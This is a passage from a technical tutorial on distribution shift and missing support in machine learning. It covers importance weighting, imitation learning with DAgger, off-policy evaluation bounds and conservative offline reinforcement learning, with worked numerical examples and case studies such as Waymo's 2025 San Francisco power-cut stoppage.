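One reason not to use full weights is noise. In the example, only ten of the 1,000 measurements come from λ = 95, but they carry half the total weight. If the noise is the same at every load, the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of 40 measurements. A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best amount of correction depends on things the user does not know, such as how far the model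 is from the truth and how accurate the estimated weights are.

### Large neural networks

A large neural network is more like the parabola than the line, because it can often fit every training example. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, using importance weights that ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had largely disappeared.

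Their explanation draws on a theorem about simpler, linear networks. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training moves the boundary between the classes towards the position that leaves the widest margin on both sides. That position depends on where the nearest examples lie, so counting an example 256 times doesn't change it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later worked out a fuller theory of the effect.

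Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, so their evidence on covariate shift is indirect. They also found that penalizing large parameters restored some of the weights' influence, and that leaving out examples of one class clearly changed the network's predictions where down-weighting them had not.

More recent work shows that weights are useful mainly when training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but not the two rare ones until step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The paper also proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that weights can make the network learn about common and rare classes at nearly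 the same speed but don't change the end result.

Weights also matter when engineers retrain only the last layer of a large network, since this leaves far fewer parameters to fit. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that the usual weights are then too small. If the rare class makes up a share r of the data, the usual weight on it is (1 − r)/r. For a simple model with bell-shaped data and squared error, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

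(1 − r)/r + [ (1 − r)/r − 1 ] · δ / (2r − δ)

where δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. With r = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the better one is 7. If δ is more than 2r, no weight is large enough to equalise the errors. Experiments on photographs followed the same pattern, with smaller datasets needing larger weights.

In *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026, first published in a journal in 2024), Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues trained a deliberately small network, with one hidden layer, to copy a slow but accurate controller for a power converter. The controller can compute the right action for any input, so they could spread the training data evenly over the whole operating range, with no gaps in support. They then gave more weight to conditions that were common in measurements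 from real operation, which made the network more accurate in those conditions but less accurate elsewhere.

Another weakness is that the weights have to reflect every change in the inputs, including changes unrelated to the outcome. If daytime requests come from different browsers, for example, weights based on the browser add noise to the estimate even if browsers don't affect response times. To address this, Jiao and colleagues first learn a short summary of each input that keeps what matters for the prediction, then compute weights from the summary. Across six datasets, their method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. Their theory still assumes that every deployment input has some chance of occurring in training.

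### How small errors compound

So far, the inputs have changed because of the time of day. An agent can also change its own inputs, because its actions affect which states it reaches next.

This is a well-known problem in imitation learning, where a learner copies the actions that an expert, either a person or an existing controller, takes in each state while demonstrating a task. Imitation appeals to cautious operators because the learner does not have to explore. But the demonstrations contain only states that the expert reached, and the expert rarely reaches bad ones.

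Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs at most 1, and that the learner picks the wrong action in a share ε of the expert's states. Its total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

ε · T²

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil. For example, if ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the learner has about a 10% chance of making a mistake. If it never recovers, a mistake spoils 50 steps on average, so the expected loss is about 5 steps, which is within the bound of 10.

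The result is much better if the learner has a low error rate in the states that it reaches itself. If ε now stands for this error rate, the extra cost is at most

u · ε · T

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3 steps, the bound in the example is 0.3 steps. If some mistakes are beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

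Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to bring this second error rate down:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The program adds the labelled states to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and goes back to step 2.

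One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the expert's laps were all very similar and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the character trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and the data contained no examples of standing right next to one.

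DAgger fills these gaps by letting the learner get into trouble, which limits on exploration are meant to prevent. That is acceptable in a racing game, where a kart can fall off the track as often as necessary, but not with a real car. The algorithm can let the expert take some of the actions in step 2, which keeps the learner closer to familiar states, but the data then contain fewer of the learner's own mistakes.

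### Later work on imitation

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can avoid the T² problem. Their result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the learner uses one policy for all steps, and that the learner chooses from a set of policies that includes the expert's. The learner must also train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probable it considered the expert's action. For a given number of demonstrations, the learner's shortfall against the expert then grows only in proportion to T. This is because a longer demonstration contains more steps at which a wrong policy can disagree with the expert, so the error rate per step falls as T rises. Without further assumptions, no algorithm does better, even if it can question the expert during training.

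That proof does not apply to robots whose actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, because a learner can never match these exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can grow exponentially with T. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own, if the learner's policy is a smooth function of the current state. The demonstrations can fit two different systems equally well, and a policy that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them.

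Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain imitation avoids this if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, a condition similar to the variation that control engineers require when they estimate parameters. In simulations, having the learner commit to several actions at a time also helped. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

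Researchers have also used DAgger to train language models that work as agents. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer and colleagues point out that such an agent bases each action on the whole history of its work, including its own earlier reasoning, so the history can become unfamiliar even if the files it is working on are familiar. In their method, the student model starts a task and the expert model takes over at a random point.

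Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software, with a larger model as its teacher. Either the student or the teacher, picked at random, acted on each turn, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher also supplied the correct action for every turn. On a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, the student solved 27.3%, compared with 22.9% after plain imitation. A student with 8 billion parameters solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4% after plain imitation.

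Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in states the student reached through its own actions. Under plain imitation, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the mixed method, it stayed near 0.10. This supports their explanation that the improvement came from training on the student's own states.

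### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Social media videos showed several Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

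Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm that they are making the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. So many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park.

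Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution in its early days, and reports that it worked well in smaller power cuts. For a single car, a dark traffic light was a rare input that had become common, which is covariate shift without missing support. Waymo says the cars already had a suitable response. But the confirmation system received far more simultaneous requests than the rule had been shown to handle. Like configuration A, the system worked well at low load and became very slow at high load.

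On this account, the failure was mostly procedural. The delays arose because many cars needed the same staff at once, and no car could have learned about that from its own driving. Waymo could have tested beforehand how many requests its staff could handle by sending them thousands of simulated ones, much as a network operator adds dummy traffic at night. Better training might still have led the cars to ask for help less often, and Waymo is now giving them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

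## Off-policy evaluation when some actions were never tried

Before operators change a policy, they often want to estimate from existing logs how well the new one would do, which is called off-policy evaluation. It resembles the correction for covariate shift, except that the weights correct for how often the agent took each action instead of how often each situation occurred.

Suppose a service is quiet 80% of the time and at its peak the other 20%. It can take one of two actions, A or B, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

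| | Share of time | Average reward of A | Average reward of B | How often the logs try B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 80% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Peak | 20% | 0.2 | 0.9 | never |

The best policy takes A when the service is quiet and B at peak. This switching policy is worth 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, while always taking A is worth 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The logging policy never took B at peak, so the operators can't get the 0.9 from the logs, and they need it to compare the two policies.

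Each decision in this example stands alone. Policies that act over many steps raise further problems, which the next section covers.

### Three estimators

Importance weighting averages the logged rewards after scaling each one up or down. If x is the situation, a the action and r the reward, then for n logged cases

V_IW = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · rᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where π(a | x) is the probability that the target policy takes action a in situation x, and π₀(a | x) is the same probability for the logging policy. If the target policy always takes B in quiet periods, for example, each quiet case with B gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The method needs no theory of how rewards arise, but large weights make it noisy. A common variant, self-normalised importance weighting, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This usually reduces the noise, at the price of a small bias.

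The second estimator fits a model r̂(x, a) of the average reward to the logs, then averages its predictions for the actions that the target policy would take:

V_M = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a)

This is less noisy, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's answer and adds a weighted average of the model's errors on the logged cases:

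V_DR = V_M + (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))

Suppose the model estimates A's average reward in quiet cases as 0.9 instead of the true 1.0. Its estimate for always taking A is then 0.76. Quiet cases with A make up 72% of the log and have a weight of 1/0.9, and the model's estimate for them is 0.1 too low on average, so the correction adds 0.08 and gives the right answer, 0.84. With enough data, the estimator is correct if either the model or the logging probabilities are correct, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust.

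The doubly robust estimator isn't always the most accurate, though. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) compared the methods on simulated office tasks where an AI agent chose among eleven tools. When conditions had changed since the model was fitted, the doubly robust estimator had an average error of 0.023, against 0.095 for the model alone. With a linear model and unchanged conditions, the model alone did better, with an error of 0.014 against 0.027.

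### When overlap fails

Importance weighting requires overlap, or full support, which means that the logging policy must have some chance of taking any action the target policy might take in the same situation. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) lists five related estimators that need the same condition, including the self-normalised estimator.

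To see what goes wrong without overlap, let p(x) be the share of cases in situation x and r(x, a) the true average reward. The expected value of the importance-weighted estimate is

Σₓ p(x) · Σ π₀(a | x) · [ π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ] · r(x, a)

where the inner sum runs only over actions that the logging policy sometimes takes in situation x, because no others appear in the log. The two π₀ terms cancel, which leaves the true contribution of those actions. The contribution of all the others is missing, so

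bias = − Σₓ p(x) · Σ π(a | x) · r(x, a), with the inner sum over actions never tried in x

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives this formula. In effect, importance weighting counts every unsupported action as earning zero. For the switching policy, the bias is −0.2 × 0.9 = −0.18, so the expected estimate is 0.80. This is below the 0.84 for always taking A, so an operator who trusted the estimate would reject the better policy.

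A guess of zero can be harsh or generous, depending on the reward scale. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing about the service, but it puts the rewards between −1 and 0, so zero is now the best possible score. Importance weighting then estimates the value of the switching policy as 0 (the true value is −0.02) and the value of always taking A as −0.16. These estimates rank the right policy first, but they would do so even if B failed every time at peak. Similarly, an operator who measured response times would treat an untried configuration as one that answers instantly.

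In a 2020 image classification experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues, policies learned with plain importance weighting were much worse when rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. In simulations in *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025), the bias of importance weighting grew as the logs covered fewer decisions.

Self-normalising doesn't help either, because it assumes that the uncovered cases would earn as much as the covered ones. For the switching policy, the weights average 0.8, so the estimate tends to 0.80/0.80 = 1.00. This happens to be close to 0.98, but it would be 1.00 whatever B earned at peak.

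| | Switching policy | Always A |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Importance weighting | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Self-normalised | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| What the logs can establish | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.84 |

The last row follows from the range of the rewards. The quiet periods contribute 0.80, and the peaks contribute between 0 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. Longer logs would not narrow this interval without further assumptions.

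As with covariate shift, weights that average less than 1 are a warning sign. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that the expected shortfall equals the share of the target policy's decisions that the logs do not support, here 20%.

### Why the doubly robust estimator cannot fill the gap

The doubly robust estimator corrects a model's errors with logged cases, and the log has no case of B at peak. For the switching policy, its expected value is therefore

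0.80 + 0.2 · g

where g is the model's guess for B at peak. The correction repairs any error in the quiet part but leaves g as it is.

Many guesses fit the log equally well. If B always earns 0.2 less than A, then g = 0 and the estimate is 0.80. If B earns 0.8 whatever the load, the estimate is 0.96. Both assumptions reproduce the three known averages exactly, but the switching policy comes out worse than always taking A under the first and better under the second.

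In Sachdeva and colleagues' 2020 experiments, doubly robust learning did well as long as the reward model was good, but its performance fell substantially when the model had fewer input features. A method that limited how often the new policy could take unsupported actions was unaffected, since it used no reward model. Li's 2026 evaluation software reports a policy's value as not identified whenever the policy uses a tool that never appears in the logs.

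### Effective sample size

The usual measure of how far a few heavily weighted cases dominate an estimate is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of cases when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one case has nearly all the weight.

The effective sample size can be high even when overlap fails. In a log of 10,000 cases from the example, the switching policy gives a weight of 1/0.9 to the 7,200 quiet cases with A and zero to all the others. The effective sample size is then 7,200, although the log contains no information about the results of the action the policy takes at peak.

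Suppose the operators now allow B in 1% of peak cases. This adds about 20 cases of B at peak, each with a weight of 100. The effective sample size falls to about 480, even though the log is more informative and importance weighting is now unbiased. The average weight rises from 0.8 to 1, reflecting the improvement, so it is worth checking both numbers.

### Sepsis treatment

Doctors often treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy learned from intensive-care records. Every four hours, it recommends one of 25 combinations of doses.

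Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, evaluated a replica of the AI Clinician with self-normalised importance weighting. The replica appeared to do better than the physicians, but a policy of never giving either treatment appeared to do better still.

Never treating patients with sepsis is plainly a bad idea, and the result probably has the same cause as the self-normalised estimate of 1.00 in the example. A patient's record counts towards the no-treatment policy only if the physicians gave neither treatment at any point. They usually treated the sickest patients, so the remaining records came mostly from milder cases.

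The AI Clinician had a similar problem. Matsson and Johansson used ten representative patients to summarise the records and see where its advice departed from practice. For two of them, the AI Clinician recommended a moderate dose of fluids with a low dose of vasopressors, a combination that physicians never gave to such patients. The estimate therefore did not reflect these recommendations. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed this either, because weights exist only for treatments that someone gave.

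Matsson and Johansson also measured the error in a simulator, where they knew the true value of a policy. With survival scored as 1 and death as −1, the estimates for records of 15 steps were off by 0.40 on average, even with an ordinary neural network as the model of the physicians' choices. Estimation is difficult partly because nobody knows how likely the physicians were to choose each action, so those probabilities must be estimated too.

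Tamano later tackled an easier problem using different intensive-care records. The target policy made one decision per patient, whether to give a vasopressor in the next hour, and the reward was whether blood pressure was at least 65 mmHg an hour later. The effective sample size was 13,676 out of 16,043. All four estimators put the policy's value at about 0.95, but most patients reach that blood pressure anyway, and the reward does not measure survival.

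### Bounds from smoothness

The interval from 0.80 to 1.00 is honest but too wide to decide between the two policies. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow such intervals by assuming that an action's average reward changes only gradually from one situation to the next. If d(x, x′) is the distance between two situations, the reward may differ between them by at most L · d(x, x′). For an action that the logs never tried in situation x, this gives

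max [ r̂(x′, a) − L · d(x, x′) ] ≤ r(x, a) ≤ min [ r̂(x′, a) + L · d(x, x′) ]

where the maximum and minimum run over all the situations x′ in which the logs did try it. The model r̂ now only has to be accurate where there are data.

In the example, if the distance between quiet and peak is 1 and L = 0.3, B earns between 0.5 and 1.0 at peak, and the switching policy is worth between 0.90 and 1.00. Any L below 0.6 is enough to prefer the switching policy to always taking A. But A's own reward falls by 0.8 from quiet to peak. If B might be just as sensitive to load, L has to be 0.8, and the interval is again 0.80 to 1.00. To justify a smaller L, the operators would need some reason to think that B is less sensitive to load than A.

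Khan and colleagues tested the method on one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose articles at random. They kept only the records that would have come from a cautious policy that showed less promising articles only to users who were likely to click. From these they estimated the click rates of less cautious policies, for which between 4.3% and 16.8% of the cases lacked overlap. A fitted model alone overestimated the click rates. With L = 1, the method's intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than those based only on the range of the rewards. With larger values of L, the method's intervals consistently overlapped the confidence intervals from the full random data.

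L is hard to choose. In a second test, on a dataset of yeast proteins, L = 1 contradicted the fitted model in almost every sample of 2,000 or more cases, so the researchers could rule it out. But data can't show that a value of L is large enough, because the reward may change much faster where there is no data, as server A's response time does at high load.

Khan and colleagues therefore advise working out which values of L would justify the decision, then asking whether those values are plausible, instead of fixing L in advance. For one of the Yahoo policies, L had to be at most 0.5 to guarantee a click rate of 4.5%.

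More recent work also uses bounds where overlap is weak but not absent. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) estimates the effect as usual where the probability of treatment is above a threshold, and elsewhere assumes only that outcomes lie within a known range. The result is informative if the group below the threshold is small compared with the effect in the rest. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, argues that reporting bounds is the correct answer when support is missing and not a sign of a weak method.

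### Comparing two policies

We can sometimes tell from the logs which of two policies is better without knowing how good either one is. The switching policy and a policy of always taking B both take B at peak. B's unknown reward there adds the same amount to both policies' values, so the switching policy is better by 0.8 × (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.16.

Li proves a general version. For rewards between l and u, the data leave the difference between two policies uncertain by

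(u − l) · E[ Σ |π(a | x) − π′(a | x)| ]

where the sum runs over the actions that the logs never tried in x. If the policies treat those actions identically, the width is zero. For the switching policy against always taking A, it is 0.2: the difference lies between −0.04 and 0.16, so the logs can't settle which is better.

This suggests a cautious way to upgrade a system. The new policy decides only where the logs cover both its choice and the old policy's, and the old policy decides everywhere else. In five tests on public data about choosing software functions, the logs always identified the gain from this combined policy, apart from sampling noise, but never the value of either original policy. In all five, the noise was too large to certify an improvement. The combined policy also keeps the old policy's mistakes, such as taking A at peak in the example.

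### Pessimism

A learner that searches many policies for the highest estimate tends to find one whose estimate is too high. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, address this by choosing the policy with the highest value of

V̂(π) − R(π)

where V̂(π) is the estimated value and R(π) is a margin of error, which is large for policies that the data cover poorly.

Suppose B is tried in only 0.1% of quiet cases in the logs. A log of 10,000 cases contains about eight quiet cases with B, each with a weight of 1,000. If each reward is a success or a failure, about one log in five will contain nine or more successes with B by chance. In those logs, importance weighting gives B an estimated value of at least 0.90 from the quiet periods, against 0.80 for A. A learner that trusts the estimates would switch to B. But the standard error on nine successes is about 0.30,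 so a learner that subtracted even one standard error would stay with A.

Jin and colleagues proved that with this method the learned policy's shortfall depends on how well the data cover the best policy, however poorly they cover the others. Earlier guarantees required every action to be reasonably common in every situation. The new guarantee still requires overlap for the best policy, and the logging probabilities must be known.

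In the quiet-and-peak example, the best policy takes B at peak, which the data don't cover. A pessimistic learner would assume the worst about that action and always take A, losing 0.14. Plain importance weighting does the same when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because it treats untried actions as earning zero, the worst possible reward.

### Using earlier situations

Tamano's estimator tries to work around missing overlap by basing the weights on an earlier situation, such as the load an hour ago. The logging policy may never take B at peak, but whatever the load was an hour ago, the service is sometimes quiet now, so B has some chance of being taken and the weights are finite.

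This requires overlap given the earlier situation. It also requires that, for a given earlier situation and action, the reward model's error not depend on the current situation. In the example, the model may be wrong about B, but its error must be the same in quiet periods and at peak. It must therefore correctly predict that B earns 0.1 more at peak, although the logs contain no evidence of this.

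In simulations where the assumption held, with 1,000 logged decisions and five actions, the method's error stayed near zero over most of the range, while the errors of the three standard estimators rose sharply as overlap disappeared.

Many operators impose a hard cut-off, such as never using B above a certain load. Economists call a study of such a rule a regression discontinuity design. Earlier methods could extend its results to the whole population only by assuming straight-line relationships. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) shows that much weaker assumptions are enough, but some assumption about what happens beyond the cut-off is still necessary.

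### Small randomised trials

The most direct remedy is to try the missing action occasionally. In the example, 20 random trials of B among 2,000 peak cases would usually be enough. If each reward is a success or a failure, the standard error of B's average is 0.067, while its lead over A is 0.7. A does so badly at peak that even if B always failed, the expected loss would be only 20 × 0.2 = 4 units of reward, out of more than 8,000 that the service earns over the whole log. This assumes that the reward scale includes all the harm a failure can do, which it would not if one bad trial could bring down the whole service.

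In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of introducing new actions. They adapted a dataset of labelled documents so that the old policy could choose among 8,000 labels, with 2,000 new ones available. A new policy counted as safe if it earned at least 95% of the old policy's reward. They ran the test 30 times with each of three old policies of different quality.

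Two methods that relied on a reward model broke the limit in every run, earning 56% to 84% of the old policy's reward. A simple trial that followed the old policy 95% of the time, and otherwise picked a new label at random, could not break the limit because rewards were never negative. In practice it earned about 98% to 99% of the old policy's reward.

Kiyohara and colleagues' own method requires a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's value to stay above the limit. In a single deployment, it never broke the limit, but with the best of the three old policies it chose new labels only 1.1% of the time. They therefore deploy several policies in turn and apply the limit to the average so far. If the early policies perform better than the limit requires, later ones can be riskier, and a single deployment may fall below the limit.

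With five deployments, the method chose new labels between 2.4% and 10.8% of the time and broke the limit in 2 of 90 runs. Both failures occurred with the best old policy, where the method could build up little margin. With that policy, the simple 5% trial tried new labels about twice as often as the method did and never broke the limit.

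## Learning a whole policy from cautiously collected data

When an action affects which states the agent reaches later, a log without that action also lacks everything that would have followed from it.

This is a serious problem for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of records without trying anything itself. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many records such an agent needs if the operators must fix the logging policy in advance, for example because someone has to approve it. With S states, A actions per state and episodes of H steps, the worst case requires a number of episodes on the order of

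A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

to find a policy within ε of the best. This holds even for the best possible choice of logging policy. If the agent can instead adapt its exploration to what it has already seen, the number grows only polynomially, like a fixed power of S, A and H.

### A chain of ten choices

The proof uses a kind of combination lock. Suppose the agent starts at one end of a chain of ten states and has four actions in each. One action leads to the next state, and the other three lead to a dead end where it earns nothing. The only reward comes from taking the right action in the last state. That reward is noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is either 0.2 or −0.2. The agent has to find out which, because it should complete the chain only if the average is positive.

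A logging policy that picks actions at random completes the chain with probability 1/4¹⁰, or about once in a million episodes. Because of the noise, completing it once is not enough. According to the proof, the agent needs more than

A^H · ln(1/(4δ)) / (8ε²)

episodes to keep its chance of failure below δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 21 million.

An agent that adapts can do the same job in about 100 episodes. Once it has found the right first action, it repeats that action and experiments only with the second, and so on down the chain. It wastes at most three episodes per state, or 30 in all. About 70 observations of the final reward are then enough to get its sign right 95% of the time.

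Choosing actions at random is the best fixed logging policy for the worst case, and a cautious policy does worse. If it takes the right action only 1% of the time in each state, because that action looks unusual or risky, it completes the chain on average once in 10²⁰ episodes.

One-step problems avoid this difficulty. With H = 1, the formula gives A/ε², since every trial of an action shows its reward directly. Operators can plan to try each action equally often, and passive data are then about as useful as active data, provided there is overlap. The amount of data needed also stays manageable if the system has few states, because the chain needs a new state for every step. A simulator that engineers can start in any state helps too, since they can test the last link without going through the other nine.

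### Why a nearly optimal start does not help

Operators often have a policy that already works well, but Xiao and colleagues proved that improving it does not take much less data in the worst case.

In the chain, a policy that goes straight to the dead end earns 0 and the best policy earns at most 0.2, so the first is never more than 0.2 from the best. But following it yields no data about the rest of the chain, where any improvement would have to come from. To guarantee a policy within 0.1 of the best, the agent still has to learn the sign of the final reward and needs at least 21 million episodes.

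Few real tasks are as unforgiving as a combination lock, and a worst-case result doesn't show how often the worst case occurs. But offline learning can also fail on much easier problems because of how most algorithms estimate values.

### How unfamiliar actions become overrated

Q-learning and its relatives estimate Q(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For each record of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

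r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The maximum runs over every action that is possible in s′, whether or not the data contain it. In large problems, a neural network fills the gaps by generalising from the actions it has seen.

Suppose that ten actions in a state are equally good and the data contain only one of them. The network's estimates for the other nine have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but the update uses the highest, which is about 0.45 too high on average. That error enters the estimate for the previous step, even though the data contain the action taken there. If this happens at each of ten steps, the estimate at the start is about 4.5 too high (ignoring the discount). The policy is also more likely to choose the overrated actions, so it moves away from the behaviour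 that the data cover.

An agent that acts for itself soon corrects such errors by trying the overrated action and seeing that the result is worse than predicted, which an offline agent never does.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated this on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They trained a standard algorithm on three sets of a million recorded steps: varied data with a lot of random noise, data from another agent as it learned, and the actions of a trained expert. In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. Even with the expert's data, it quickly learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates grew without limit. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported similar failures on Atari games when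 all the data came from a single policy.

### The tandem experiments

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked more closely at how one agent learns from another's experience. They trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. In each pair, the active agent played, and both agents learned from its records in the same batches and order. The two networks differed only in their random starting weights.

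The active agents learned to play, but the passive ones generally failed. After 100 million steps, the two agents in each pair disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average. The active agent had rarely tried the actions it considered bad, so the passive agent had little evidence about them and sometimes rated them highly.

The maximum in the update rule mattered less than researchers had thought. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets, it stopped overestimating values relative to the active agent, but the performance gap shrank only a little. The more basic problem was that the network generalised badly to actions that were rare in the data, and the maximum made this worse.

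In another version, the researchers copied an agent that already played well, stopped the original from learning, and kept training the copy on the original's games. The copy started with exactly the policy that was producing its data, yet its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. In the first tandem set-up, extra training on the same data also made the passive agent worse.

Data from the passive agent's own play did help. The gap became much smaller when this data made up 10% to 20% of the training data, and disappeared at 50%. The gap also narrowed when the active agent took more random actions. This fits the imitation learning results, where a learner improved by training on the states its own mistakes led to. Operators who want to limit an agent's exploration may therefore still gain a lot from allowing a small amount of it.

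### Pessimism as an algorithm

If the agent can't collect any data of its own, it can at least be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a widely used algorithm, CQL. It trains the network to minimise

α · ( E_policy[Q] − E_data[Q] ) + ½ · E_data[ (Q − target)² ]

where E_policy averages over the actions that the new policy would take in the recorded states, E_data averages over the actions in the records, and the target is the one from the update rule. The first part lowers the values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. The second part keeps the estimates close to the evidence where there is any. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

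In a problem small enough for a table with one entry per state and action, the minimum is

Q(s, a) = target − α · ( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1 )

The ratio in the brackets is the importance weight from off-policy evaluation. Suppose α is 0.01 and the new policy always takes a certain action. The action's value falls by about 0.001 if it makes up 90% of the records for the state, and by 0.99 if it makes up 1%.

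Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value. In their experiments, CQL often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods.

As in one-step problems, pessimism protects the agent from actions that look good in the data by chance, but it doesn't supply missing information. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that no algorithm can remove the loss caused by gaps in the data about what the best policy would do.

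### When estimates are too low

Pessimism can also cause trouble later, when the operators let the agent practise. Suppose its policy earns 0.5, but the pessimistic estimate is 0.1. If the agent then tries a different action and earns 0.3, it switches to that action because 0.3 is higher than the estimate, even though the old action was better. It returns to the old action only after more experience corrects the estimate.

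*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in agents trained with CQL. Performance fell when online practice began and recovered as the value estimates rose to a realistic level. *Cal-QL* changes one line of CQL so that the penalty cannot push an estimate below the value of a reference policy. This is usually the logging policy, whose average reward the agent can calculate from the data. If the logging policy earned 0.4 in the example, the estimate falls no lower than 0.4, and an action that earns 0.3 no longer looks attractive.

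They tested both methods on 11 simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand. Scores range from 0 to 100, and regret ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst.

| | Score before practice | Score after practice | Regret during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, average of 11 tasks | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| Cal-QL, average of 11 tasks | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL, turning a pen in the hand | 55 | 13 | 0.86 |
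| Cal-QL, turning a pen in the hand | 79 | 99 | 0.11 |

The pen task was an extreme case. CQL finished above its starting score in nine of the 11 tasks, so its poor performance was usually temporary.

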